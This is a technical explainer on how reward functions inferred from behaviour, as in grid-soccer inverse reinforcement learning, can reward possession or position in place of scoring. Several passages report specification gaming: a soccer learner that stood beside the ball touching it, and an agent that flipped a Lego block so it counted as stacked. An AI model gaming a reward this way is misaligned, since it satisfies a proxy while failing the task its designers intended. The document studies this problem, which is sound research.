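# Proxy objectives in reward functions inferred from behaviour: ball possession and position in place of scoring

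## What an inferred reward is and what makes it a proxy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) estimates a reward function from behaviour. An analyst watches an agent act, assumes that it is acting well by some standard, and infers a rule that assigns a number to each situation and would make the behaviour sensible. This rule, called the inferred reward, may give high values to the wrong things. A soccer player's true objective is to score and to stop the other side from scoring, but the player also spends a lot of time near the ball and near the goal in pursuit of that objective. An inferred reward can therefore give high values to having the ball or standing in the right place and still be consistent with every move the analyst saw. A machine trained to maximise that reward may keep the ball and never shoot.

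People who write rewards by hand run into the same problem. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and a programmer usually writes the reward. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999), which examines which bonuses a designer can add without changing the best policy, describes a soccer learner built by David Andre and Astro Teller. Because possession matters in soccer, Andre and Teller had added a reward for touching the ball. The learner stayed beside the ball and touched it repeatedly.

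*Evolving Team Darwin United* (Andre and Teller, 1999) describes a scoring scheme that would have given little reward for the behaviour in that episode, though it does not mention the episode itself. Andre and Teller bred a team for a 1998 simulated soccer tournament by genetic programming, a method that keeps the better programs of each generation and recombines their code. They ranked the programs using an ordered list of successes. Getting near the ball could improve a player's score by at most a thousandth of a point, and kicking it by at most a hundredth. A goal was worth a whole point, and 30 points separated a win from a loss. Each item outweighed everything below it combined, so once a team could score, staying near the ball added almost nothing to its score.

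Later designers of soccer robots have used weights and caps for the same purpose. *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives scoring a weight of 1,000 and speed towards the ball a weight of 0.05. Ignoring discounting, a robot would have to approach the ball at unit speed for 20,000 steps to match the reward for one goal. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) rewards its humanoid striker more the faster the ball travels towards the goal, but caps that reward at 6.0 to keep the robot from exploiting it. The robot also receives a reward of 1 for every step on which its head camera has the ball in view.

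The problem also occurs outside soccer. DeepMind (2020) collected around 60 cases in which an agent got reward without doing the task. In one, the designers wanted a red Lego block stacked on a blue one, and rewarded the agent for the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent turned the red block upside down, which raised that face without stacking the blocks.

Such repairs depend on somebody knowing which term is the objective and which is only a hint. A designer who assigns 1,000 to one term and 0.05 to another has made that decision where a colleague can check it. An inferred reward often has no such terms. It may be a long table of numbers or the weights of a neural network. The analyst may not know the true objective either, since people often infer a reward in order to find it. An inferred reward can therefore reward possession without anybody having decided that it should.

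### A soccer game on a grid

Lin, Beling and Cogill (2014), in *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Zero-sum Games*, study a simplified version of soccer. Two players, A and B, stand on a board of four rows and five columns, and one of them has the ball. On every turn, both simultaneously choose to step north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the player with the ball may shoot instead. If they land on the same square, the ball can change hands. A scores by carrying or shooting the ball into either of two squares on the left edge, and B does the same on the right. Players can shoot from any square, but shots succeed more often from close range. After a goal or a miss, the players return to their starting squares and one of them gets the ball at random.

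A *state* is everything about the game that affects what can happen next, which here means where A stands, where B stands and who has the ball. Twenty squares for A, twenty for B and two possible owners of the ball make 800 states. An *action* is a step, a pause or a shot. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. The probabilities matter because an opponent can block a predictable player. Lin and colleagues modelled their board partly on Littman's (1994) *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which includes a simple two-player game whose best policy is random.

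A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, or to each state and action. The simplest such function for the true objective gives A +1 for scoring a goal, −1 for conceding one, and 0 for everything else. The game is *zero-sum*, so B loses whatever A gains.

Rewards that lie in the future count for less. A *discount factor*, written γ and set at 0.9 in the grid game, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that a goal three steps away is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. Adding up everything a player can expect from a state onwards gives the *value function*:

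$$V^{\pi}_{r}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,r(s_0)+\gamma\, r(s_1)+\gamma^2 r(s_2)+\cdots \;\middle|\; s_0=s\,\right]$$

Here r is the reward function, π is the policy, s is the starting state, and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. 𝔼 is the average over all random outcomes. A state's reward and value can differ greatly. When A has the ball one step from an open goal, the reward in that state is 0 because nobody has scored yet, but the coming goal alone contributes 0.9 to its value.

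### From play back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with r and looks for the policy of highest value. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, take the opposite direction: given behaviour that is already optimal, recover the reward. If π* is the policy the analyst observed, the task is to find an r for which

$$V^{\pi^*}_{r}(s)\;\ge\;V^{\pi}_{r}(s)\quad\text{for every state } s \text{ and every policy } \pi.$$

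In words, a player who wanted r could not have done better by playing any other way. The analyst does not have to check all of the infinitely many alternatives. Oh's lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning* derives a shorter test from Ng and Russell's paper, for rewards that depend only on the state. In each state, the observed action must lead to next states that are at least as valuable, on average, as those any other action would lead to, assuming the player follows the observed policy afterwards.

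Many rewards can make the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always does, because all policies are then equally good. *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from the Indian Institute of Science, includes an exercise on finding an obvious solution of this kind, then covers the extra criteria that different methods use to choose one reward.

A second player complicates the comparison, because the value of A's policy depends on what B does. Lin and colleagues point out that an analyst can treat B as part of the environment only while B's policy stays fixed. They assume that A and B play a *minimax* pair of policies, in which neither player can gain by changing alone. The formula then applies to each player with the opponent's policy held fixed. Because B's reward is the negative of A's, a single reward table has to satisfy both sets of conditions. Lin and colleagues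 choose the most probable table that does so under a *prior*, a probability distribution over reward functions that the analyst assumes before seeing any play.

Their set-up gives the analyst both players' complete policies, including the probability of each action, as if the analyst had watched them play for a very long time. In a real match, an analyst sees one action at a time and has to estimate those probabilities, which makes the task harder.

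### How possession and position get into the reward

A *proxy objective* is a quantity that accompanies the true objective in the observed cases but that the reward function rewards for its own sake. Possession is an obvious candidate, since a team can seldom score without first having the ball. Even when only goals earn reward, the value function gives possession value because it can lead to goals. Possession becomes a proxy when the reward function also gives reward for possession itself, whether or not a goal follows.

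Karwowski, Bai and colleagues argue in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that in practice it is often better to treat any reward function as a proxy for the true objective than as its definition. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measured once it becomes a target. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the first reference to the law to "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", a paper by the British economist Charles Goodhart that the bank published in 1976 in the proceedings of a July 1975 conference in Sydney. Karwowski and colleagues apply the law to trained agents, arguing that training harder on a proxy may at first improve performance on the true objective, but that once the two diverge, further training makes it worse.

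An inferred reward can include possession or position because the analyst assumes it, because the data cannot rule it out, or because the players seek it as a means to scoring. The reward values may look the same in all three cases, but each case needs a different correction.

The grid game shows clearly how a proxy can enter an inferred reward by assumption. Lin and colleagues imagine an observer who knows that the players are trying to score somewhere on the board but does not know where. One of the observer's starting guesses, or priors, rewards A in every state in which A has the ball. Another rewards A for having the ball anywhere in the leftmost column and adds something for taking a shot. These are sensible guesses for someone who has never seen the rules. But the method looks for the reward nearest to the prior that is still consistent with the observed play, so any part of the prior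 that the play does not contradict can reappear in the result and be mistaken for a finding. Their grid experiments measure how much harm this does under different priors. An analyst who suspects this problem can change the prior and see whether the inferred reward for possession changes.

Even an analyst with no prejudice about possession may be unable to rule it out as part of the reward. Suppose nobody can win the ball from A, a goal gives a reward of 1, and play stops when A scores. The analyst sees A walk straight to the goal every time. Suppose the reward also includes c for every step on which A has the ball before scoring, and future rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. One step from goal, scoring at once gives a total return of c + 0.9, while holding the ball for ever gives c + 0.9c + 0.81c + ... = 10c. Scoring is better as long as c is below 0.1. The observed play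 therefore fits c = 0 and c = 0.05 equally well, and more observations of the same play will not distinguish them.

The difference shows when conditions change. If an engineer uses the reward with c at 0.05 to train a new player with a discount factor of 0.99, scoring at once is worth 1.04 and keeping the ball for ever is worth 5, so the new player never scores. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) show more generally that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data.

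In the remaining case the analyst is right that the players want the ball. They work to get it and give up other things to keep it, but they want it for the sake of goals. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) illustrates this confusion of means with ends using the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns her tastes from her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, and the assistant can't tell which from the choice alone. It should cook vegetables more often if she likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she eats vegetables for her health and would enjoy ice cream.

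The formula for IRL allows the second reading of Alice's choice because it compares values, and a state can have a high value with no reward of its own. Players can therefore chase the ball even if possession has a reward of 0. A method goes wrong when it treats a choice as evidence about immediate reward alone. Marklund and colleagues argue that common methods of learning rewards from human choices do this, and so tend to give high reward to states from which a person expects good things later. In soccer, such a method would treat the 0.9 value of having the ball in front of an open goal as the reward for standing there with it.

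Marklund and colleagues argue that a reward of this sort can do harm, even though it leads a learner through the same intermediate steps that a good player takes. They construct a small environment in which mixing a little value into the reward is enough to produce the worst possible result. The mixing is dangerous there because the rewarding state is hard to return to often, while a state on the way to it is easy to stay in. Soccer comes close to meeting both conditions, since goals are rare and a player can stand beside the ball until someone takes it away. Designers often create the same mixture by hand when they reward intermediate steps to speed up learning, as Andre and Teller did when they rewarded their learner for touching the ball.

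## Choosing the prior: the soccer grid experiments

Lin and colleagues tested how much the analyst's starting guess, or prior, matters in the grid game by running the same method on the same play six times, each time with a different prior. They then had a player act on each of the six inferred rewards. One player lost every game that had a winner. Its reward was inferred from a prior that assigned reward to having the ball anywhere on the board and included no assumptions about how the rewards were related.

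### What the observer has to find out

The squares of the board are numbered from 1 to 20, left to right and top to bottom. Player A starts on square 9 and player B on square 12. A scores in squares 6 and 11, in the middle of the left edge, and B scores in squares 10 and 15, in the middle of the right edge. The chance that a shot goes in depends only on where the shooter stands. *Comparison of Multi-agent and Single-agent Inverse Learning on a Simulated Soccer Example* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2014) lists these chances for the same board. Shots from a goal square always go in. The chance is 0.7 from one step away, then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with each further step, and 0 from the two far corners.

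These chances are part of the reward. A goal is worth 1, so a shot with an even chance of going in has an expected reward of 0.5. An observer who recovers the reward for shooting from each square therefore also recovers the shooter's chance of scoring from that square.

The observer knows that the game is zero-sum and how the players and the ball move, including the *exchange rate*, which is the probability that the ball changes hands when both players land on the same square (0.6 in the observed games). The observer does not know the goals or the shot chances. Lin and colleagues computed both players' complete policies from the true reward, so their results contain no error from watching too few games.

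### How the method picks one reward

The method treats the reward as a list, r, with one number for each state and each pair of simultaneous actions. The player with the ball has six actions and the other player has five, so the 800 states give 800 × 6 × 5 = 24,000 numbers that matter.

The next step is to work out what each pair of actions is worth to A, counting both the immediate reward and what follows:

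$$Q(s,a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a,b)\,V(s')$$

Here a is A's action, b is B's action, and p is the probability that the two actions lead from state s to state s′. V is the value to A of continuing from s′ if both players follow the observed policies.

The observed play is a minimax pair if neither player could do better by switching to some other action in any state:

$$\sum_b \pi_B(b\mid s)\,Q(s,i,b)\le V(s),\qquad \sum_a \pi_A(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a,j)\ge V(s)$$

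The first condition must hold in every state for every action i open to A, and the second for every action j open to B. The second inequality is reversed because B wants A's total to be low. Since the observer knows both policies, Q and V are weighted sums of the numbers in r with fixed weights, so each condition is a linear inequality in r. Eleven actions in each of 800 states give 8,800 inequalities for 24,000 unknown numbers, and a great many lists satisfy all of them.

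Lin and colleagues choose among those lists with a Gaussian prior, a bell-shaped distribution with a mean μ and a covariance Σ. The mean is the analyst's starting guess for every reward. The covariance describes which rewards the analyst expects to rise and fall together. The observed play only rules rewards in or out: a reward that makes the play a minimax pair stays in, and any other reward drops out. The most probable reward is then the one that solves

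$$\text{minimise}\quad \tfrac12\,(r-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(r-\mu)\quad\text{subject to the inequalities above.}$$

This is a *quadratic programme*, which minimises a quadratic function under linear constraints, and standard software can find its unique solution. The function measures how far r lies from the guess, and the covariance determines how heavily it weights distance in each direction.

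The form of the problem gives the analyst's guess a lot of influence. If the guess already satisfies the inequalities, the method returns it unchanged. This includes a guess of zero everywhere, because a reward of zero fits any play. If a list r satisfies the inequalities, so does 2r. Doubling the guess therefore doubles the answer, so the overall size of the inferred rewards comes from the analyst.

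### Three guesses and two beliefs about structure

Lin and colleagues tried three means, which they call weak, median and strong:

- The *possession guess* (weak) gives A 0.8 in every state in which A has the ball and −0.8 in every state in which B has it.
- The *goal-column guess* (median) gives A 1 for having the ball anywhere in the leftmost column and 0.5 for taking a shot from any square. It gives A −1 when B has the ball in the rightmost column and −0.5 when B shoots. Everything else gets 0.
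- The *goal-square guess* (strong) is the same, except that the payments of 1 and −1 apply only on the true goal squares.

The paper describes the goal-column guess inconsistently. It places A's possible goals on the right but then assigns A's points to the left, where A actually scores. The left side is the version that fits the rest of the paper.

All three guesses contain a proxy. The possession guess rewards having the ball, and the goal-column guess rewards standing with the ball in two squares, 1 and 16, that are beside the goal but not in it. Even the goal-square guess assigns the same value to a shot from the far corner as to a shot from next to the goal.

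Lin and colleagues combined each guess with two covariances. The weak covariance treats every reward as independent, so learning that one value is wrong gives no reason to change any other. The strong covariance links rewards that the analyst believes to be equal. Here the analyst assumes that the reward for a shot depends only on where the shooter stands, and that all other actions within any one state earn the same reward.

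A case with two rewards shows how much the links change the penalty for departing from the analyst's guess. Suppose the analyst guesses 0 for both. If the two are independent, the penalty is 0.5 for raising one of them by 1 and 1 for raising both by 1. Now suppose the analyst believes they are equal. The calculation needs the inverse of the covariance, and a perfectly linked covariance has none, so Lin and colleagues add 0.0001 to its diagonal. The penalty is then about 0.5 for raising both rewards by 1 and about 2,500 for raising only one, so the method will move linked rewards together or hardly move them at all.

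### How the six inferred rewards performed

Lin and colleagues judged each inferred reward in two ways. First, they calculated the root-mean-square error between the shot chances it implied and the true ones, over the 20 squares for each player. Second, they simulated matches between B and a third player, C, who had learned a reward from watching A and B. C used a minimax policy for the learned reward, and B used one for the true reward.

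The matches took place at exchange rates of 0.4, 1 and 0, none of which C had observed. Testing C at new rates is fair because an analyst usually infers a reward function to act well in new conditions. Each pairing played 10,000 rounds, and the percentages cover only the rounds that somebody won.

| C's starting guess | Covariance | Error in shot chances | Won at rate 0.4 | Won at rate 1 | Won at rate 0 |
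|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Independent | 0.4535 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Possession | Linked | 0.0671 | 49.58% | 49.78% | 50.66% |
| Goal column | Independent | 0.2169 | 37.62% | 38.95% | 36.29% |
| Goal column | Linked | 0.0387 | 49.70% | 49.63% | 49.84% |
| Goal squares | Independent | 0.2058 | 37.63% | 37.32% | 49.31% |
| Goal squares | Linked | 0.0259 | 49.16% | 49.75% | 49.84% |
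| None: C knows the true reward | – | – | 49.95% | 50.08% | 49.43% |
| None: C acts at random | – | – | 22.78% | 19.22% | 22.91% |

The players are evenly matched, so C can expect to win about half the time at most. C does so with all three rewards that have linked covariance, and the differences among them are about as large as chance would produce in 10,000 rounds. A player who picks every action at random wins between 19% and 23% of the decided games, partly because it sometimes shoots. The player with the possession guess and independent covariance never wins, which is worse than random play.

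### Where the possession reward came from

A and B played only for goals, so the payment of 0.8 for possession came entirely from the analyst's guess.

The possession guess assigns a reward of 0.8 to any action taken with the ball, so it implies that every shot has a 0.8 chance of going in, even from the far corner. Using 0.8 for every square would give an error of about 0.49 in the shot chances. After the method had used two complete policies, the error was 0.4535, so the play had barely moved the shot rewards from the analyst's guess. Using 0.5 for every square would have done better, with an error of about 0.31.

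With linked covariance, the same guess and the same play gave an error of 0.0671, probably because the links let the method apply evidence about one entry in the list r to many others. When A shoots from square 8, B can be on any of 20 squares and can make any of five moves, so r has 100 entries for what is really one number. Under independent covariance, each corrected entry adds its own penalty, and the method leaves unchanged any entry that the inequalities do not force it to change. Under linked covariance, correcting all 100 adds roughly the same penalty as correcting one, and a shot that A takes in one situation determines the value of the same shot in the others. The links work similarly on the rewards for moving or standing still with the ball, which form groups of 25 within each state.

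Lin and colleagues conclude that the covariance matters more than the mean, and their table supports this for the priors they tried. At an exchange rate of 0.4, replacing the possession guess with the goal-square guess while keeping the rewards independent raised C's share from 0% to 37.63%. Keeping the possession guess but linking the rewards raised it to 49.58%.

This conclusion has two limits. The inequalities always allow the true reward, so an analyst who guessed it exactly would recover it under either covariance. The links were also correct, because on this board a shot's chance of scoring depends only on the shooter's position. Lin and colleagues did not test false links. In real soccer a defender in front of the goal makes a shot harder, so linking all shots from the same spot would force the method to ignore the defender, and the resulting error could spread through the links as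 efficiently as evidence did here.

The goal-column guess shows that play can correct a reward for position, given enough structure. The guess gives A the same reward for having the ball on squares 1, 6, 11 and 16, although only 6 and 11 are goals. Lin and colleagues checked the average inferred reward on each of these squares under linked covariance and found that the method had identified the true goals.

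Without the links, the two guesses about position led to nearly the same results at exchange rates of 0.4 and 1, but at 0 the player with the goal-square guess won 49.31% and the player with the goal-column guess won 36.29%. At that rate nobody can lose the ball in a collision, so a player can walk it to the goal without knowing what a shot is worth. Knowing the right squares is then probably enough, while a reward function that also rewards squares 1 and 16 can still lead the player to the wrong place.

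### Shots that nobody takes

Even a good prior leaves gaps where the players never take the action that the analyst wants to value. Under the minimax conditions, if A sometimes shoots from a square and sometimes moves, both actions must be worth exactly V, because otherwise A would drop the worse one. That gives the observer an exact equation. If A never shoots from the square, the observer learns only that the shot is worth no more than V, which puts an upper bound on its reward but no lower bound.

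Lin and colleagues tested this with their best prior, the goal-square guess with linked covariance. They recomputed the observed play at exchange rates from 0 to 1 and inferred the shot chances each time. The error grew as the exchange rate fell. When players seldom lose the ball in collisions, carrying it to the goal is safer than shooting from a distance. At an exchange rate of 0.2, a player who has to survive four collisions on the way still arrives with the ball with probability 0.8⁴, about 0.41, and so never takes a shot with a 0.3 or 0.1 chance of going in.

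Linked covariance cannot fill this gap because it spreads evidence among shots from the same square, and there are no shots from these squares to learn from. The inferred reward for such a shot stays near the analyst's guess of 0.5, or falls to the ceiling if the guess is above it. The error would do little harm in a game like the observed one, where nobody needs those shots. It would matter more to a player who moved to a game with frequent steals, where a long shot may be the best choice.

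### Treating the opponent as part of the environment

The results so far come from a method that uses both players' conditions at once. In their comparison paper, Lin and colleagues instead applied ordinary IRL to A alone on the same board, treating B's moves as part of the environment. This single-agent version uses only A's inequalities and infers one reward for each combination of state and A's action, averaged over B's observed actions.

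Player A then used the single-agent reward against player B, who used the two-player reward. Both rewards started from the same guess with linked covariance. Each pairing ran for 5,000 rounds at exchange rates of 0, 0.6 and 1. With the possession and goal-square guesses, B won every decided game at all three rates. With the goal-column guess, B won 77.13%, 63.23% and 62.30%, respectively.

Linking the rewards was therefore not enough to make the possession guess work in the single-agent version. That version produced a player who never won, whereas the two-player method, with the same guess and the same kind of links, had produced one level with an opponent who knew the true reward. Lin and colleagues suggest that this is because single-agent IRL assumes a passive environment, has difficulty with policies that mix actions at random, and captures only part of the information in an equilibrium.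 Their formula also suggests that a reward averaged over B's old policy goes out of date when B changes that policy, as B does at a new exchange rate.

The single-agent player did much worse with the goal-square guess than with the goal-column guess, even though the goal-square guess is closer to the truth. Lin and colleagues do not explain why. The percentages leave out rounds without a winner, so a score of 100% does not show how often the winning side scored.

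### Was the losing player keeping the ball?

A player who loses every game that has a winner might be shooting from positions with little chance of scoring, giving the ball away or holding on to it too long. The 2014 paper on the two-player method reports the losses but does not trace the moves that led to them. A later study gives better evidence because it also counts the rounds that nobody won.

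In *Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Certain General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lin, Adams and Beling (2018) drop the assumption that one player's gain is the other's loss. The observer infers a separate reward for each player and assumes only that they are adversaries. In the study's equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing policy alone, and neither is hurt when the other changes policy. The soccer board is nearly the same, and the six priors follow the same pattern, except that the possession guess is 0.5 for having the ball and −0.5 for not having it.

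C again plays with an inferred reward against an opponent who knows the true one. The entries below give the percentages of 5,000 rounds that C won and lost. The remaining rounds had no winner.

| C's starting guess | Covariance | Won / lost at rate 0.4 | Won / lost at rate 1 | Won / lost at rate 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Independent | 0 / 32.44 | 0 / 58.00 | 0 / 49.98 |
| Possession | Linked | 20.40 / 25.46 | 20.50 / 38.24 | 42.88 / 50.16 |
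| Goal column | Independent | 4.60 / 30.12 | 9.36 / 44.00 | 10.44 / 49.88 |
| Goal column | Linked | 24.86 / 24.94 | 25.10 / 24.80 | 49.97 / 50.02 |
| Goal squares | Independent | 14.90 / 30.52 | 6.80 / 42.50 | 15.42 / 50.08 |
| Goal squares | Linked | 25.26 / 24.80 | 25.00 / 24.80 | 50.14 / 49.86 |

The last column, where the exchange rate is 0, is the most informative. Collisions never move the ball, so whoever starts with it keeps it until they score or shoot. The opponent wins about half the rounds whichever prior C uses, as we would expect if the opponent starts with the ball half the time and always scores. In that case, C's figure is the share of rounds in which C started with the ball and scored.

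For the possession guess with independent covariance, that share is zero. In roughly 2,500 rounds, C had the ball from the start, nobody could take it away, and C never scored. C can hardly have been shooting, since a shot from C's starting square goes in three times out of ten. Most plausibly, C kept the ball because rewards for possession at every step can add up to more than the reward for a goal. This is an inference from the scores, as Lin, Adams and Beling do not describe C's moves.

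The study also includes a player whose reward comes from the original zero-sum method, which allows a closer check on the 2014 result. When this player and C both started from the possession guess with independent covariance, neither scored in any of the 5,000 rounds at exchange rates of 0 and 1. At 0.4, the zero-sum player won 2.40% of rounds and C won none. The smaller possession reward of 0.5 should make no difference to the zero-sum player, because scaling the guess only scales the inferred reward and does not change the best play. The player who lost every decided game in 2014 was therefore probably keeping the ball too, at least most of the time.

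A guess about position could lead to the same stalemate. At an exchange rate of 0.4, neither C nor the zero-sum player scored in any round when both used the goal-column guess with independent covariance.

But a player can fail to score even when its reward was inferred without a starting guess about possession. Lin, Adams and Beling also tested a *decentralised* method, which uses no such guess and infers each player's reward separately. It searches for a reward that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by a wide margin, and it penalises nonzero rewards. The player using it did not win a single round against C under any of the six priors. A trained player's failure to score therefore does not show, on its own, that its reward function rewards possession.

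Single-agent IRL did badly here too. Its player won rounds against C only when both used the goal-column guess with linked covariance, and even then it lost more than it won. Oddly, the same guess was also the only one that gave single-agent IRL any wins in the earlier comparison.

*Machine Learning Approaches to Multi-Agent Inverse Learning Problems*, Lin's 2017 doctoral dissertation on the zero-sum and general-sum methods, concludes that all the algorithms can recover rewards comparable in quality to the true ones. On the soccer grid, the quality of the recovered rewards depends heavily on the prior. The general-sum player matches an opponent who knows the true reward when the prior combines a guess about where the goals are with linked covariance, but it never scores when the prior combines a guess about possession with independent covariance.

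### Why a reward can look close and play badly

The 2014 experiments already gave reason for caution about judging an inferred reward by its numerical distance from the true one. When Lin and colleagues plotted C's chance of winning against the average distance, the chance dropped sharply once the distance became large enough, rather than falling steadily.

*Multiagent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Two-Person Zero-Sum Games* (Lin, Beling and Cogill, 2018), the journal version of the work, examined the effect of the prior in more detail. According to Lin and colleagues' general-sum study, it found that rewards further from the true reward tended to produce worse play, but that distance was not an accurate measure of quality and could mislead. The general-sum study therefore judged its soccer rewards by simulated matches.

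The method's inequalities help explain the finding. Doubling every number in the true reward moves it far from the original, but a player using the doubled reward would play exactly as before. Small errors in the wrong places can matter much more. In the first table, for example, the goal-column and goal-square guesses with independent covariance had almost the same error in shot chances (0.2169 and 0.2058), but at an exchange rate of 0 their players won 36.29% and 49.31% of decided games.

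Simulated matches are a better test, but they need an opponent who already knows the true reward. Lin and colleagues had one because they had written the game themselves, and they also had the players' complete policies. The general-sum study includes a small test with incomplete policy data, using a different grid game with 72 states in which two agents walk to their goals. With complete policies, the error in the inferred rewards was 0. When Lin, Adams and Beling hid the policies in one state and assumed that the agents acted at random there, the error rose to 0.0521. With 15 states hidden, it reached 0.1168.

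## What observed play cannot settle

More footage would correct the errors that come from not knowing the players' full policies. But even complete policies, like those in the soccer grid experiments, are consistent with a great many reward tables. This is a problem of *identifiability*, or whether unlimited data could single out one reward function. How much it matters depends on how the reward functions that fit the data differ from one another and on how the analyst plans to use the chosen one.

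### Zero, scaling and shaping

A reward of zero everywhere fits any play. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that any other constant reward fits too. If the player always does the same thing in the same state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for any other also fits. A learner maximising this reward would copy the observed play exactly, even though the reward does not refer to goals or the ball.

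Multiplying every reward by the same positive number leaves the best play unchanged. An inferred reward of 0.8 for possession therefore means little until the analyst compares it with the inferred reward for a goal.

*Potential-based shaping* changes a reward more drastically. The analyst picks any function of the state, called a potential and written Φ, and adds a term to the reward whenever play moves from a state s to a next state s′:

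$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in their 1999 paper that adding F never changes which policies are best. To see why, add up the extra reward over the first T steps of play, discounting as usual. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), and the second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁). The two terms in s₁ cancel, and so does every later pair except at the two ends:

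$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

As T grows, γ^T approaches zero and the total shaping reward approaches −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every policy from a given state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the policies keep their order.

The argument also holds for two players, because it does not depend on who chose the actions. In a zero-sum game, A's total changes by −Φ(s₀) and B's by +Φ(s₀) whatever either player does, so a minimax pair of policies is still minimax.

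*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) also shows the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from positive scaling, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

### A possession reward that does no harm

Suppose an analyst of the grid game chooses a potential of 0.8 when A has the ball and −0.8 when B has it. With a discount factor of 0.9, A receives the following extra reward on each step:

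| What happens on the step | Calculation | Extra reward for A |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the ball | 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.8 | −0.08 |
| A wins the ball | 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.8 | 1.52 |
| A loses the ball | 0.9 × (−0.8) − 0.8 | −1.52 |
| B keeps the ball | 0.9 × (−0.8) + 0.8 | 0.08 |

Although a goal is worth only 1 in this table, that doesn't mean A cares more about winning the ball than about scoring. A can't win the ball twice without losing it in between, and the penalty for losing it cancels the gain.

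The extra reward also gives A no reason to hold on to the ball. If A keeps it for ever, the extra reward is −0.08 at each step, for a discounted total of −0.08 × 10 = −0.8. If A scores at once, the game restarts with either player equally likely to have the ball, so the average potential of the next state is 0 and the extra reward for that step averages 0.9 × 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. The steps after the restart add 0 on average, because their extra reward totals −0.8 if A gets the ball and 0.8 if B does. The two plans therefore differ only by the goals, as they did before the analyst added the extra reward.

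A possession term of this form is therefore harmless in this game, but most possession rewards don't have this form. To give A 0.8 for each step of keeping the ball, the potential would have to be −8 when A has the ball and 8 when B has it, and A would then lose 15.2 for winning the ball. A per-step possession reward without that penalty is not potential-based shaping. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known failures of reward design to bonuses that lack the potential-based form. Andre and Teller's learner stayed beside the ball because it received such a bonus for every touch.

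### Harmless only under the same rules

Skalse and colleagues argue that ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits the data leads to the same result. An analyst who wants only the best policy for the observed game can therefore accept ambiguity from shaping. The analyst in the grid experiments, however, needed learned rewards that also worked at exchange rates the observed players had never faced.

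Changing the exchange rate can make the harmless possession term harmful. The reward tables in those experiments have one entry for each state and pair of actions, so a shaping term is entered as an average over the possible outcomes. When A carries the ball into B at the observed exchange rate of 0.6, the entry is 0.6 × (−1.52) + 0.4 × (−0.08), or −0.944. At an exchange rate of 0, A always keeps the ball in a collision, so the entry should be −0.08. The entry in the table is still −0.944, which gives A a reason to avoid collisions even though it can no longer lose the ball in them.

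The problem is worse if the reward may also depend on the next state. Suppose A gets 6 for keeping the ball in a collision and −4 for losing it. At an exchange rate of 0.6, A loses the ball in 60% of collisions, so the average reward is 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0, and the observed play looks the same as if collisions had no reward. At an exchange rate of 0, A always keeps the ball, so every collision earns A six times as much as a goal.

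Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If new rules change what an action leads to, a reward can fit the old play perfectly and still give that action any average value in the new game. They note that the proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. Lin and colleagues' tables rule out the collision reward of 6 and −4, but not the outdated penalty of 0.944.

Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. If an engineer trains a player with a discount factor of 0.99 but leaves the four numbers in the table as they are, the numbers no longer cancel, which leaves a penalty of 0.072 for every step that A ends with the ball. With a discount factor of 0.8, there would instead be a reward of 0.08 for each of those steps.

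### What a map of rewards can mean

Perfect play gives less information about a player's reward than play with occasional mistakes. In the earlier example, a perfect player one step from goal scored at once whether the reward for each step with the ball was 0 or 0.05, so its play could not distinguish the two. A player who sometimes makes mistakes would hold the ball a little more often with the second reward, because waiting to score would then lose less reward. An observer can therefore infer how much reward each mistake loses from how often the player makes it.

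Cao and colleagues study a player of this kind. The player receives a small bonus for varying its actions, and as a result chooses every action with some probability and better actions more often:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\lambda}\right)$$

Q and V are again the total worth of an action and the value of a state, but both now include future bonuses. The size of the bonus is λ, and a larger λ makes play more random. A reward of zero no longer fits ordinary play, because it would make this player choose every action equally often. If the analyst knows λ, they can also determine the scale of the reward from play.

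Shaping is still possible. Taking logarithms and writing out Q gives an equation for the reward:

$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The observed play fixes the first term on the right, but v can be any function of the state. Cao and colleagues prove that each choice of v gives exactly one reward under which the observed policy is best and v is the value function. The last two terms together form a shaping term with potential −v.

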